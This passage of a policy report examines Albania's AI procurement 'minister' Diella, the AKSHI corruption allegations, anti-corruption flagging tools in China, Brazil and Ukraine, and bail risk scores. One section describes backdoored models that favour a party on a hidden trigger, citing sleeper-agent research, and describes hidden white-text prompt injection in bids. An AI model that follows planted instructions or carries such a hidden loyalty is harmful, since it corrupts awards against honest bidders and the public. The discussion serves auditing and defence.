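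Rama also gave figures that suggest older reforms have achieved a good deal. Contracts negotiated directly with a company, without prior notice, fell from 31 per cent of procedures in 2012 to 2.4 per cent last year. In 2025, 23 per cent of Albanian contracts attracted only one bid, compared with 32.3 per cent in the European Union. Diella cannot have produced these results, because its procurement tools were still being prepared. The single-bid figure is weaker evidence of competition than it looks, because a tender with one real bidder and two sham ones counts as having three bids.

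The government could still reverse course easily. A new decree could remove the title, and the ministries would not have to relearn any tasks because they have not given any up. Reversal would become harder if the ministries came to depend on the central system for their specifications and evaluations and let go of the staff who used to write them.

### The case against AKSHI's officials

In December 2025, Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors (SPAK) took action against eight people over AKSHI's own purchasing. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reports that the agency's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and its deputy director were placed under house arrest. The others were a senior Tirana police officer, three businessmen, and two men whom prosecutors accuse of leading the scheme. SPAK alleges that the group chose the winners of AKSHI tenders in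 advance and used intimidation and violence to make competing companies withdraw their appeals. It accuses the three businessmen of helping with fictitious invoices and sham bids.

IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) summarises later reporting by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists. Prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of taking kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. They also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him unless he dropped appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. The authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash.

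No court has tried these allegations. As of August 2026, prosecutors had charged the director, the deputy director and two owners of technology companies, but indicted nobody. In September, five people and five companies asked the High Court to lift the seizures of their assets, according to fax.al's *Dosja e AKSHI-t/ Mirlinda Karçanaj dhe 4 të tjerë*. BalkanWeb's *Rrjeti i Agasit/ Mes tenderëve të AKSHI-t, pengmarrjes së Meçes* describes how the investigation had by then widened to suspected links with the police and the intelligence service. Karçanaj, now the former director, appeared at the prosecutors' office on 12 October. Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK* reports that she was still under investigation and had to report to the authorities.

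The government's argument for Diella is that software, unlike procurement officials, cannot be bribed. But the officials who were in charge of building Diella are accused of rigging procurement. The tenders in question did not include Diella's own development, so the case is not evidence that anyone tampered with the system.

### Where someone can still rig a tender

Scoring the bids is only one of several stages in a tender. Suppose an AI did all the scoring perfectly and did nothing else.

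| Stage | What happens | Who could still rig it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Officials describe what they want to buy and set the minimum qualifications, the price ceiling and the scoring weights | The official who drafts it, or a company that "helps", can add a condition that only one firm meets |
| Invitation | The office publishes a notice and companies submit bids | An official can set a very short deadline or leak the ceiling, and companies can agree who will win and submit sham bids |
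| Scoring | The AI applies the weights to the bids | Officials cannot raise a friend's score by hand, but whoever sets up the system or supplies its data still can |
| Award | An official signs, and losing bidders may appeal | The official can cancel the tender and start again, and a criminal can frighten a loser into dropping an appeal |
| Contract changes | The office and the winner agree changes to price, quantity or deadline | A contract manager can approve generous extras for a company that won with a low price |
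| Payment | An inspector confirms delivery and the office pays | An inspector can certify work that nobody did, and the company can invoice for it |

The AKSHI allegations fall almost entirely outside the scoring stage. Prosecutors suspect that officials wrote criteria to favour certain companies, which happens at the specification stage. Sham bids are part of the invitation stage, and threats against rivals are part of the award stage. Fictitious invoices are used either to extract the payment or to move the money afterwards. If the allegations are true, the group would have had little reason to bribe whoever scored the bids.

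An invented example shows how much the specification can decide. A ministry wants a new records system, and two companies, North and South, are likely to bid. North will charge €1 million and South €1.25 million. For experience, South will get 90 points out of 100 and North 60. For price, the lowest bid gets 100 points, and any other bid gets 100 multiplied by the lowest price and divided by its own price. North therefore gets 100 points for price, and South gets 100 × 1 ÷ 1.25, or 80.

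| | North | South | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price counts 70%, experience 30% | 70 + 18 = 88 | 56 + 27 = 83 | North |
| Price counts 50%, experience 50% | 50 + 30 = 80 | 40 + 45 = 85 | South |

North wins if price counts for more than 60 per cent of the total, and South wins if it counts for less. Either weighting is easy to defend in public. An official who knows the market can guess both bids fairly well, choose equal weights, and so hand South the contract at an extra cost of €250,000 before anyone has bid. If an AI then scores the bids without error, it will confirm the official's choice and make it look neutral.

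A minimum qualification works even better. Suppose the official requires every bidder to have completed five similar systems for public registries in the past three years, and only South has done so. North is disqualified before the scoring starts. South's bid is the lowest because it is the only one left, so it gets all 100 points for price whatever it charges. If someone has leaked a ceiling of €1.5 million, South can bid exactly that.

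The Albanian plan partly meets this objection because it would also use Diella in drafting the specification. A system that compared each draft with hundreds of similar tenders could detect that only one company in the country met the fourth condition. This would be better than leaving the draft to one official, but only if someone had to act on the warning, as with tools that flag suspicious contracts for investigators. Once the system writes the specification itself, a corrupt official or company also has a strong reason to influence the system.

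### Builders, instructors and data suppliers

When an evaluation committee loses discretion to an AI, that discretion passes to people whom bidders rarely meet: those who build the system, those who instruct it, and those who supply its data.

Builders decide how the system turns a bid into a score. They could add a line of code that gives one company extra points, but a competent auditor would probably find it. A hidden loyalty is harder to find, because the model treats everyone properly until a condition known only to its builder is met, and then favours one party. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) showed in *Sleeper Agents* that the basic technique works. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour from their largest models. In a tender,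 the trigger could be an unusual phrase on page 40 of a bid.

Detecting a hidden objective depends heavily on access to the model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could study the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. A losing bidder who receives a score sheet has even less access than the fourth team. None of the allegations against AKSHI's officials involves a hidden loyalty, and planting one in a model takes more skill than writing a biased specification.

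The second group, the instructors, need no technical skill. An official may be able to change the system's priorities with a sentence or a slider. The die-roll experiments by Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2025, suggest that the form of the instruction affects how honest people are. Roughly three-quarters of participants stayed honest when they had to write an explicit rule for what the machine should report after each roll, and about half did when they chose a set of example reports for it to learn from. Only 15 per cent asked for full accuracy when they used the dial.

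Procurement officers might behave in a similar way. An instruction to give 20 extra points to South is plainly corrupt, and most officials would hesitate to type it. An instruction to "give proper weight to proven local experience" may have the same effect, but the official who writes it can believe, or at least claim, that it is sound policy. This suggests that such systems should require officials to state weights and conditions as explicit numbers, never as general goals.

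The third group can decide a tender without interfering with the AI. Rama's virtual company files would draw on more than 40 public registers. If companies with unpaid taxes cannot bid, a clerk who takes a bribe to record a false tax debt, or who delays correcting a real mistake until the deadline has passed, could exclude a company just as a corrupt evaluator could. Today the company can bring its own certificate to the tender office. Under the new model it would have to notice the error in time and get another office to fix it. Abolishing certificates would save honest companies a lot of work, but it would also give corrupt companies more reason to tamper with the registers.

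A procurement model could also be trained on past contracts. The Tirana Times describes very high net profits relative to revenue as a distinctive feature of companies that won AKSHI contracts. High profits alone don't prove that the tenders were rigged. But a model trained on rigged tenders to recognize good bids would favor companies like the past winners, even if nobody involved in the new decisions was corrupt.

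Bidders supply data too. Language models sometimes follow instructions in the documents they read, so a bidder could hide a line of white text in a proposal telling the model to award full marks. Engineers can strip out hidden text and test for such tricks, but a bidder only has to find one trick they missed.

### The case for a checkable process

Defenders of the plan can answer that all of this is easier to catch in software than in a committee. An AI's inputs, instructions and scores can all be logged, so an auditor can run the evaluation again. An auditor can't do that if five evaluators settle on a winner over dinner and write up their reasons afterwards.

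Rama made a version of this argument at the November presentation. Gazeta Shqip's *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni* reports that he said losing bidders would be able to check the process by hand, sheet by sheet, and that it would not be confined to Diella's screen. A second avatar, Gjoni, will soon take on some procurement tasks. Rama hopes that once the two avatars have mastered the process, people will believe that the winners won fairly and the losers deserved to lose.

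The reply is a good one if the records exist and people outside the government can use them. In August 2026 IntelliNews noted that the government had promised auditable decisions but had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders. For the reply to hold, the government would need to publish at least the following for each tender:

- every draft of the specification, with the name of whoever added each condition, whether a person or the system;
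- the scoring weights and the instructions to the model, fixed before the first bid arrives;
- the exact version of the model, and the register entries it used for each company, with the date of each entry;
- the score the model gave each bid, and the name and reasons of any official who departed from it;
- all later changes to the contract, and all payments under it.

The second and third items are harder than they look. A supplier may update a model without telling its customers, and the same language model can give slightly different answers to the same question. The government would have to require a frozen version with fixed settings. Before the tender opens, it could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the files, a short code calculated from them that would no longer match if anyone changed a single character. A matching fingerprint would show that nobody switched the model or the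 weights after seeing the bids, but not that the model and weights were fair in the first place, so independent auditors would also need the kind of access that the three successful teams had in the hidden-objectives experiment.

Bids contain trade secrets, so the public could not see everything. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the weights, scores, changes and payments, and give the full record to an independent review body. AKSHI should not be the only keeper of the logs, because anyone who can edit them can also remove the evidence of the edits.

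Rama's version relies on losing bidders to do the checking. They are often the best people for the job because they know the market and have a reason to complain. But prosecutors in the AKSHI case suspect that losing bidders did complain, with good grounds, until somebody threatened them. A perfect log would not have helped a man who had been kidnapped to make him withdraw his appeals. It might have helped if auditors, journalists and other companies could also have read it, because they could have raised the same complaints after he was silenced.

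## Software that searches for corrupt officials and contracts

Most anti-corruption software has a smaller job than the one Albania announced for Diella. It searches records for officials, companies or contracts that look suspicious and flags them to someone who decides whether to investigate. It does not pick the winner of a tender. Such a system only informs, which is the first of the four steps, and how much power it has depends on who gets the flag and what they do next.

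### How the tools find suspects

The simplest method is to link records that different offices keep. In 2026 The Reporters' Collective, a group of Indian investigative journalists, did this by hand after a tip from a whistleblower. They looked at army tenders for sand-filled barriers and underground bunkers, in which four businesses kept bidding against each other. Company filings and tax records showed that a mother controlled two of the businesses and her son controlled the other two. The family's businesses had won 18 of the 33 tenders the journalists examined. The tendering platform's rules forbid businesses with the same people behind them from competing in the same tender, but the army's buyers had missed the connection. A director of one company denied collusion. Software could make the same comparison for every tender if the office running it had access to these records.

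A second method uses red-flag rules, in which people describe patterns that often accompany fraud and software searches for them. *Inteligência artificial para identificação de indícios de fraude e corrupção* (Menezes, 2021) lists rules that Brazil's federal audit court has used. A notice that demands a letter of accreditation from the manufacturer may be steering the contract to one firm, and bidders that share an accountant, address or telephone number may be faking competition. Rules can also flag contracts already awarded. In late 2025 StateWatch, a Ukrainian think tank, helped add a flag to the national procurement system for any contract with three or more amendments. Such rules are easy to explain, but honest firms trigger them too, since two rival builders in a small town may well use the same accountant.

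The third method is to train a model on past cases labelled by investigators. According to Hertie School's *How public organisations can use AI in anti-corruption*, researchers have built models that detect fake suppliers from images and models that detect collusion between companies and public authorities. A trained model can pick up patterns that nobody thought to write down. But it learns only from the cases that investigators caught, so if they have always pursued village heads and left governors alone, it will have little basis for detecting corruption by governors.

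### China's Zero Trust and its successors

The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party's internal control bodies built a system that its researchers called Zero Trust. The main public account is a 2019 South China Morning Post article, *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off*. Zero Trust could search more than 150 protected government databases and map officials' social relationships. It looked for events such as an unusual rise in savings, a new car, or a bid for a government contract in the name of an official, a relative or a friend. It then calculated how likely the event was to be corrupt and alerted the authorities if the result exceeded a set threshold. It could also use satellite images to check whether a village had received a road the government had paid for. Discipline officials spent many hours tagging unusual entries in the data by hand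 to train the system.

From 2012 the system caught 8,721 government employees in offences such as embezzlement, nepotism and misuse of public funds. Some went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment. The newspaper did not report how many people the system flagged in total, so nobody can work out how often it was wrong.

It is also unclear whether Zero Trust found more than ordinary investigators would have. The trial covered 30 counties and cities, about 1 per cent of the country's administrative area. Over roughly the same period, China disciplined an estimated 1.4 million party members and government employees, or about 14,000 for an average 1 per cent of the country. Zero Trust found 8,721. The comparison is rough, because the trial areas were poor and remote and may have had fewer officials than average.

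One researcher said that the system could quickly point to a corrupt official but was "not very good at explaining the process". People therefore had to check its results. Zhang Yi, a discipline official in Ningxiang, Hunan province, said that his agency used the results only for reference and that humans always made the final decision. He said the system's main purpose was to save officials at an early stage of corruption, and a computer scientist on the project said that a superior could contact a flagged official to prevent worse mistakes. Because the same flag could lead to a friendly phone call or a prison sentence, the people who handled the flags had a great deal of discretion.

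By 2019 Mayang county, Huaihua city and Li county, all in Hunan, had switched the system off. A researcher suggested that they "may not feel quite comfortable with the new technology". Corrupt officials may have wanted to be rid of it, but there was also a reasonable legal objection. Some officials in Xiushui county, where the system was still running, pointed out that no law or regulation authorised a computer to search sensitive databases. The local governments did not answer the newspaper's questions, so their motives are unknown. They appear to have taken the task back easily. The ability to do that usually protects the public, but in this case it may have protected the officials the system was monitoring.

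Later reports concern other Chinese systems. The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* describes an AI tool in Zhejiang province that flagged possible misconduct in the tendering for several public projects. In January 2025 the local anti-corruption agency detained Feng Jiang, who administered state-owned assets. Investigators found that Feng had taken hundreds of thousands of yuan from bidders to bribe members of tender review committees, and a court sentenced Feng to two and a half years. An agency staff member said that there were too many tenders to check each one, and that the data gave people leads to follow up step by step. OECD's *AI System Uncovers Corruption in Public Bidding in Zhejiang, China* (2026) refers to several verified cases. The account of Feng's case comes from a state television series about corrupt officials, and its makers had little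 reason to mention flags that uncovered no misconduct.

China's central government wants to go further. Guidelines from its main planning agency and seven other bodies, which The Standard reported in early 2026, call for AI that supervises review committees' decisions and uses "human-like" reasoning to make recommendations. That would be the second of the four steps, although the guidelines still describe evidence of bid rigging as a "reference" for the authorities.

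### Alice, Rosie and Dozorro

Brazil's Office of the Comptroller General (CGU), which audits the federal government from within, created Alice, a program that reads tender documents and emails auditors about possible problems. In 2016 it shared the program with the Federal Court of Accounts (TCU), the outside auditor, which adapted it. The OECD's *Robot Alice* reports that the CGU's version now alerts more than 500 people, including prosecutors and court staff.

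According to Dantas and Martins (2022), in *Estudo sobre a eficácia e a eficiência do uso da ferramenta Alice*, an auditor at the CGU, usually working alone, assesses each alert within seven working days. The auditor either closes it or starts a preventive audit, if possible before the bids are due. In 2020 Alice sent 1,276 alerts, which led to 77 such audits, or 6 per cent. Auditors take up only high-risk tenders, so the other alerts were not necessarily wrong.

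Dantas and Martins also checked 17 alerts from 2021 about three state-owned technology and telecommunications companies and found that 13 were unfounded. They chose these companies partly because the data was easy to get, and state-owned companies follow a different procurement law from most agencies, so Alice may be more accurate elsewhere. Three of the correct alerts led the companies to change their tender notices in time, and the CGU recorded a benefit of R$18.4 million.

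At the TCU, auditors select the riskiest tenders and then question the agency concerned. Menezes traced about thirty tenders from 2017 to 2020 where this produced measurable savings. In one, an army school for sergeants had planned to spend R$473,760 on catering for 14 events a year, with a choice of prawns or Japanese food. It cancelled the tender after hearing from the TCU. The TCU opened a case that could lead to penalties for officials over only one of these tenders, for office furniture, and that case was still pending when Menezes wrote.

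Menezes had expected to show that Alice identifies fraud and corruption, but concluded that it mainly prevents waste, much of which comes from mistakes. This may be partly because the auditors warn officials early. A corrupt official can then withdraw the notice just as a careless one would, and nobody needs to find out whether the official was corrupt or careless.

Rosie, another Brazilian tool, is not run by a government office. Volunteers and a small paid team built it in 2016, with donations from 1,286 people, to check the expenses that members of the lower house of Congress claim back. *Citizens and Their Bots That Sniff Corruption* (Odilla and Veloso, 2024) reports that in January 2017 the group sent the lower house 587 requests about 971 reimbursements and received 62 answers. The group then went to the audit court and prosecutors, who would open a formal procedure only if the damage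 exceeded R$10,000 or R$76,000, depending on the case. The improper meal claims that Rosie was good at finding were too small for them to pursue.

The group then had Rosie post expense claims it had flagged as suspicious on Twitter, naming the politician and asking the public to check them. Nobody has to act on these posts. By July 2021 monthly donations covered only 62 per cent of what the project needed, and its new host, Open Knowledge Brazil, no longer treated Rosie as a priority.

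Ukraine's Dozorro, which operates outside government, has had more success. Since 2016 the country has published data on all its public procurement through an electronic system called Prozorro. Transparency International's Ukrainian branch runs Dozorro, which uses this data to find suspicious tenders. In 2018 it added a version that assesses each purchase on a combination of risk factors and selects the most doubtful, according to Ukrinform's *ProZorro system to be enhanced with artificial intelligence* (2018). Activists then examine the tenders and can appeal to the buyer or a regulator. Transparency International Ukraine's *Analytics for procurement* reports about 41,000 risky tenders processed since November 2017, 37,000 appeals and more than 5,800 tenders "fixed", worth over $273 million in total. The Ukrainian state has a parallel system that sends automated flags to government auditors,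 according to the OECD's *Digital tools to monitor and predict risks*.

| Tool | Who receives the flag | What they do with it | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Trust | Party discipline officials | Check it, then warn the official, punish or drop the matter | 8,721 people caught, out of an unknown number flagged |
| Alice (CGU) | Mainly government auditors | Assess it and open an audit if the risk is high | 77 audits from 1,276 alerts in 2020 (6%) |
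| Alice (TCU) | Court auditors | Question the agency about the riskiest tenders | One case against officials from about thirty tenders with savings |
| Rosie | At first the project's volunteers, later the public | Check the claim if they wish | 62 answers to 587 requests (11%) |
| Dozorro | Activists | Decide whether to appeal to the buyer or a regulator | About 5,800 of 41,000 tenders "fixed" (14%) |

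The percentages cannot be used to rank the tools, because opening an audit, answering a letter and correcting a tender are very different results. The software did not gain the power to decide anything in any of these cases, but Alice has spread to many more users and is becoming more capable. IDI's *LOTA Talks 2025 ALICE 360 V2.0 AI in Procurement Oversight SAI Brazil* (2025) reports that in a pilot of Alice's successor, Alice 360, TCU auditors completed four investigations in three hours, compared with one before.

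### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate tool can flag mostly honest people if corruption is rare. Suppose 100 of a government's 10,000 officials are corrupt, and its software flags 90 per cent of the corrupt officials and 5 per cent of the honest ones. It would flag 90 corrupt officials and 495 honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt | 90 | 10 | 100 |
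| Honest | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags, about 15 per cent, are correct. The other 495 are false positives. There are 99 honest officials for every corrupt one, so a small error rate among the honest produces many of them.

The software is useful if a flag only starts an inquiry. About fifteen in every hundred inquiries would find a corrupt official, compared with one in a hundred if investigators picked officials at random. But the software does great harm if a flag triggers a sanction such as dismissal or a frozen salary, because the government then punishes more than five honest officials for every corrupt one. False flags are just as serious a problem when software scores benefit claimants for fraud.

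An inquiry can remove most of the errors if it tests each case independently. Say investigators recognise 90 per cent of the corrupt officials they investigate and wrongly condemn 5 per cent of the honest ones. They will find against 81 corrupt officials and about 25 honest ones, so 77 per cent of those findings are correct. This assumes that the investigators and the software make unrelated mistakes. Investigators who simply trust the software add no protection, and even those who check for themselves may draw the same wrong conclusion if an official's savings rose because of an inheritance that no register records.

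This is why Zero Trust's difficulty with explanations matters. A finding such as "these two bidders share an address" gives an investigator something to check and the accused something to answer, while a score alone gives them neither. An inquiry must also have a real chance of clearing people. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Twelve Years Later, Did China’s Sweeping Anticorruption Campaign Deliver?* (2024) judges that defendants caught up in China's campaign "stand little chance", and in such a system opening an inquiry may be close to imposing a sanction.

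The result also depends heavily on how common corruption is. If 10 per cent of the officials were corrupt, the same software would flag 900 of them and 450 honest ones, so two-thirds of its flags would be correct. If a government tested a tool in its most corrupt agency and then used it everywhere, a larger share of the flagged officials would be innocent than the test had suggested.

### Choosing whom to examine

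A detection tool can be accurate and still serve a corrupt purpose. For example, the leader of a ruling party with two equally corrupt factions could run the software only on the rival faction. Every resulting conviction may be sound, while the leader's allies keep stealing and face fewer rivals. This clearly fails Rothstein and Teorell's test of impartiality, but nobody could tell from the software's flags alone.

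The leader can get much the same effect as openly excluding people by setting a higher threshold for some offices, leaving certain registers out of the search, or quietly closing some of the flags. Zero Trust's coverage was selective from the start. One researcher said the project kept to remote areas to avoid large-scale resistance among bureaucrats, especially the most powerful. This may have been the only way to get a trial, but it meant that the system monitored county officials and not more powerful officials.

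In the essay *The Sword That Cuts Inward*, Xiong defends Zhejiang's system, arguing that it "polices the powerful rather than the populace" because it monitors officials and not ordinary citizens. The distinction is worth making because a county official has more power to abuse than a farmer. But it does not address the charge of selective use, which concerns which officials the party examines and who chooses them.

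A better answer is to publish the data and the flags, so that outsiders can see whom the authorities have not investigated. Ukraine comes closest. Open Contracting Partnership's *How to make better public procurement decisions with business intelligence* (2024) reports that more than 30,000 people use Prozorro's analytical tools. If a ministry's tenders trigger the same rules as everyone else's but auditors never visit it, a journalist can notice. The Indian investigation shows that outsiders can find what officials overlook, and how easily a government can limit them. The journalists could see only one year of tenders on the platform, so they could not check the whistleblower's claim that the family had won at least 48 tenders.

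Openness also has drawbacks. The CGU keeps Alice's specific rules secret on the grounds that publishing them would help people evade them, so Dantas and Martins could not discuss them. A published flag can damage an innocent person before anyone has checked it, which is a serious problem if most flags are wrong. Outsiders who question contracts also need protection. Open Contracting Partnership's *Contracts, Data and Investigations* describes how the Serbian news outlet FAR reportedly faced harassment and cyber-surveillance after raising questions about a mayor's involvement in public contracts.

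A government could avoid some of these problems by publishing flags on contracts rather than on people, and only after an auditor has dealt with them. It could keep the exact rules secret but still report how many flags each ministry received and how many the auditors pursued. These figures would expose a protected ministry without naming suspects, as long as an independent reviewer confirmed that the software had covered every ministry in the same way.

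### Effects on prices, competition and prosecutions

Drawing on the CGU's records, the OECD reports that Alice's alerts led agencies to suspend or cancel more than R$9.7 billion in tenders between 2019 and 2022. The CGU, using its own method, counted R$1.3 billion in financial benefits over the same years. Menezes estimates that the TCU's version prevented R$291 million in spending between 2017 and 2020.

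These figures do not measure the effect on prices, because they rely largely on what agencies expected to pay, and competition might have brought the price down anyway. In one case Menezes studied, the air force cancelled a tender for hiring event equipment, estimated at R$4.65 million, and issued a new one estimated at R$1.02 million. The estimate for hiring a portable toilet fell from R$1,447 to R$300, which suggests that the first figure was badly inflated. But the air force also changed some quantities, and bidders might have undercut the old estimate.

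The CGU could measure the effect of investigating alerts much better with little extra work. Its auditors investigate only a small share of alerts, so it could choose at random among those of similar risk and later compare prices and numbers of bidders between the cases that were investigated and those that were not. None of the published results for Alice, Rosie or Dozorro includes such a comparison.

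Prosecutions are easier to count, and there are few of them. Feng's conviction is a clear example of a flag that led to prison, and some of the people Zero Trust caught were also jailed. In Brazil, Menezes found one pending case that might lead to administrative penalties. Alice can still be useful without leading to penalties, since stopping a bad contract is cheaper than recovering the money later. But cancelled tenders do not show that a government has kept a promise to catch corrupt officials.

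A detection tool might also deter corruption. Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025), in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, tested this in a laboratory with a die-roll game like that of Köbis and colleagues, adding a penalty if a check exposed a lie. When participants knew how the check worked, they cheated about as much under a human checker as under a machine. When the process was unclear, they cheated more under the machine. Fewer participants told small lies there, and they tended either to be completely honest or to claim the maximum.

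The participants were not officials and nobody was paying them bribes, so the result may not apply to a ministry. But it is evidence against the assumption that fear of a machine they don't understand makes people honest. For tools like Alice, whose rules are secret, it suggests explaining clearly how auditors check alerts and what the penalties are, even if the exact patterns that trigger alerts stay confidential.

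## Risk scores in bail and sentencing

Risk scores help judges in American criminal courts decide whether a person goes to jail, much as alerts from Brazil's Alice prompt inquiries into contracts. Courts have used these scores since at least the 1970s, so researchers have had time to find out what happens when officials see a statistical prediction before making the final decision themselves.

At a bail hearing, soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home to await trial or must first pay money. Bail is supposed to bring defendants back to court and protect the public, but people who cannot pay stay in jail without having been convicted. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes Keith White, who was arrested in Kentucky in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges, could not pay the $7,500 bail the judge set, and spent 83 days in jail before trial. At sentencing, a judge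 may use a risk score to help choose between prison and a milder penalty.

Supporters of risk-scoring tools promised consistency, less bias and often fewer people in jail. The American Constitution Society (2018) describes the hope that scores would standardise decisions and reserve jail for the riskiest offenders. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* gives another reason for using the tools, the belief that they predict reoffending better than unaided people do. Supporters seldom promised less bribery, so the history of these tools is weak evidence about corruption, but it is good evidence about impartiality and about how much authority shifts from judges to the tools when judges receive a score.

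### What goes in and what the judge sees

The simplest tools are points tables. Kentucky's table, which the state used from March 2011 to July 2013, had twelve yes-or-no questions and a maximum of 24 points. Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. Judges saw the level but not the score. An invented defendant might have scored as follows:

| Answer | Points |
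|---|---|
| No verified local address for the past 12 months | 2 |
| No verified means of support | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 2 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 |
| New charge while another case is pending | 7 |
| Total | 14 (high risk) |

Half of this total comes from the pending case. If a clerk had recorded the case as dismissed the day before, the defendant would have had 7 points and a moderate rating. Some of the other points depend on whether a pretrial officer managed to verify an address or a job. Officials can still do favours through the answers they record, even though the points are added by a fixed rule.

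A private foundation developed the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a more modern points table. According to *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), the PSA's designers derived the weights for its nine factors from 750,000 observations. The factors include the defendant's age, past convictions and missed court dates. The PSA produces one score for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a warning flag for violence. Courts often use a local table to turn these predictions into a recommendation. That table is a policy, because someone has to decide how much risk justifies holding a person.

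COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial product from Northpointe, now called Equivant. It rates people from 1 to 10 on several scales, including the risk of any new offence and the risk of a violent one. According to *Psychological AI*, it uses more than 130 undisclosed variables, and courts have consulted it for over a million defendants. At sentencing, the judge typically sees the scores in a report that corrections staff prepare about the offender.

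The extra data COMPAS uses has not clearly made it more accurate. In an experiment by Dressel and Farid, 400 people recruited online each read 50 short descriptions of real defendants and guessed who would commit another crime within two years. They were right 62 per cent of the time on average, compared with 65 per cent for COMPAS.

### The evidence from New York

The strongest evidence for the tools comes from New York City. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues studied about 758,000 defendants who came before the city's bail judges between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm on some of these cases, using the defendants' ages, charges and criminal records but not their race. New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the algorithm predicted missed court dates. The researchers then compared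 its ranking of other defendants with the judges' decisions.

"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" estimated that an algorithm could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without increasing missed dates. The paper uses "crime" as shorthand for missed court dates, which makes the result easy to misread. Its simulations also suggested that an algorithm could reduce racial disparities at the same time.

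Any comparison of risk scores with judges' decisions has to deal with missing outcomes. The court soon learns whether a released defendant returns, but nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Researchers cannot safely assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same age and record, because the judge may have noticed something that isn't in the file, such as a threat to a witness.

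Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved this problem by comparing lenient and strict judges. Suppose chance largely determines which judge a defendant sees, and a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants while a strict judge releases 80 of another 100. The court knows how all 90 people released by the lenient judge behaved. The algorithm picks the ten it rates riskiest, and the researchers treat those ten as jailed, which leaves 80 releases, the same number as under the strict judge. If fewer of these 80 missed court than the strict judge's 80, the algorithm chose better. The researchers did not have to guess any outcomes to make this comparison.

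The algorithm passed this test, but the test covers only decisions to jail more people. The headline estimates also involve releasing people whom judges had jailed, so Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate how those people would have behaved. The estimates are still strong evidence that judges misjudge risk, though the exact percentages are less certain.

A later study of New York makes a narrower claim. The economist Ashesh Rambachan analysed 758,027 decisions and concluded that at least 32 per cent of judges made choices inconsistent with "expected utility maximization", according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?*. Roughly, this means those judges' decisions can't be explained by accurate predictions combined with any stable set of priorities. Many of the other judges may have predicted risk well but had different priorities.

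The New York simulations compare judges alone with an algorithm alone, but courts have mostly given the score to a judge who can ignore it.

### Two kinds of fairness

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that it was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk. Among people who did reoffend, Black defendants were about half as likely as white defendants to have been rated low risk.

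Northpointe replied that a high rating meant the same thing for both groups, because high-risk Black and white defendants reoffended at similar rates. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, analysed the same county's data on 6,150 defendants and found that both sides had their facts right. She also proved that a tool which passes Northpointe's test will generally fail ProPublica's if the two groups reoffend at different rates. The proof rests on an identity:

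FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the tool rates high risk.
- p, the base rate, is the share of the whole group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high risk who do reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people who reoffend whom the tool rates low risk.

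The identity follows from counting. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

Northpointe's test requires equal positive predictive value (PPV), the share of people flagged as high risk who reoffend, for both groups. ProPublica's requires an equal false positive rate (FPR), the share of non-reoffenders who are flagged, and an equal false negative rate (FNR), the share of reoffenders who are not flagged. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 for two groups of 1,000 people, but half of group A reoffends and only 30 per cent of group B does. The tool then wrongly flags about 217 of the 500 non-reoffenders in group A (43 per cent) and 130 of the 700 in group B (19 per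 cent), so it passes Northpointe's test but fails ProPublica's.

| | Group A (p = 0.5) | Group B (p = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly rated high risk (65% of them) | 325 | 195 |
| Wrongly rated high risk | 217 | 130 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 19% |

A high-risk rating is correct 60 per cent of the time in both groups, but a person in group A who would not reoffend is more than twice as likely to get one as a similar person in group B. The court could instead require the same error rates for both groups. If the tool wrongly flagged 43 per cent of group B's non-reoffenders and still missed 35 per cent of its reoffenders, it would rate about 498 people in group B as high risk. Only 39 per cent of them would reoffend, compared with 60 per cent of those rated high risk in group A.

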